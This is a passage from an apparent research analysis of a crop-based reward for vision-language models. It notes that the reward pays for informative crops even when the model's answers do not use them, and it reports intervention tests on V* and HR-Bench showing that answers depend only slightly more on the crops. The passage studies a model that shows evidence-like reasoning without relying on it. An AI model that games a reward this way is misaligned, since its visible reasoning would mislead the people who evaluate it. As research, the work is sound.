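$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+R_{\text{format}}+0.5\,S\,M.$$

$S$ is 1 if a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the group's average number of crop tokens divided by the number in the response, capped at 2, so smaller crops get a larger bonus. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the model in training uses the crops to reach its answer, which is the gap identified in the argument for doubt.

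They then compared this model with two others that use crops, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. The table gives the share of responses on V* whose crops human annotators judged to contain enough information to answer, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each intervention.

| Model | Sufficient crops (%) | Mistake in text, V* | Wrong crops, V* | Wrong crops, HR-Bench 4K | Wrong crops, HR-Bench 8K |
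|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 56.5 | −13.09 | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 43.7 | −8.20 | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |
| Trained with the crop reward | 71.7 | −17.80 | −3.66 | −0.63 | −1.66 |

The crops became much better evidence, but the answers depended on them only slightly more. On V*, the rewarded model answered a net seven fewer questions correctly when wrong crops were swapped in, compared with three fewer for Pixel-Reasoner. The average effects on HR-Bench, which uses very large images, were not statistically significant for any of the models.

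These results fit the worry, but they could also arise because Liu and colleagues kept the text fixed when they swapped the crops. Suppose a model reads a crop, writes "the cart is green" and answers from that sentence. It will still answer "green" after the swap because the sentence is still there, even though the original crop led to the answer. An experiment could rule this out by swapping the crop and having the model rewrite everything after it.

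The rewarded model was also the most sensitive to mistakes in its text. Its answers may depend more on its written reasoning, or it may be easier to mislead. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the reward, because Pixel-Reasoner is a separately trained model, not the rewarded model before training with the crop reward.

No published study appears to have tested the same model before and after step-reward training by altering individual visual claims in its reasoning or the matching parts of the image. The closest before-and-after comparison is by Yang and colleagues, who found that calibration training made stated confidence more accurate but no more responsive to errors planted in the reasoning.
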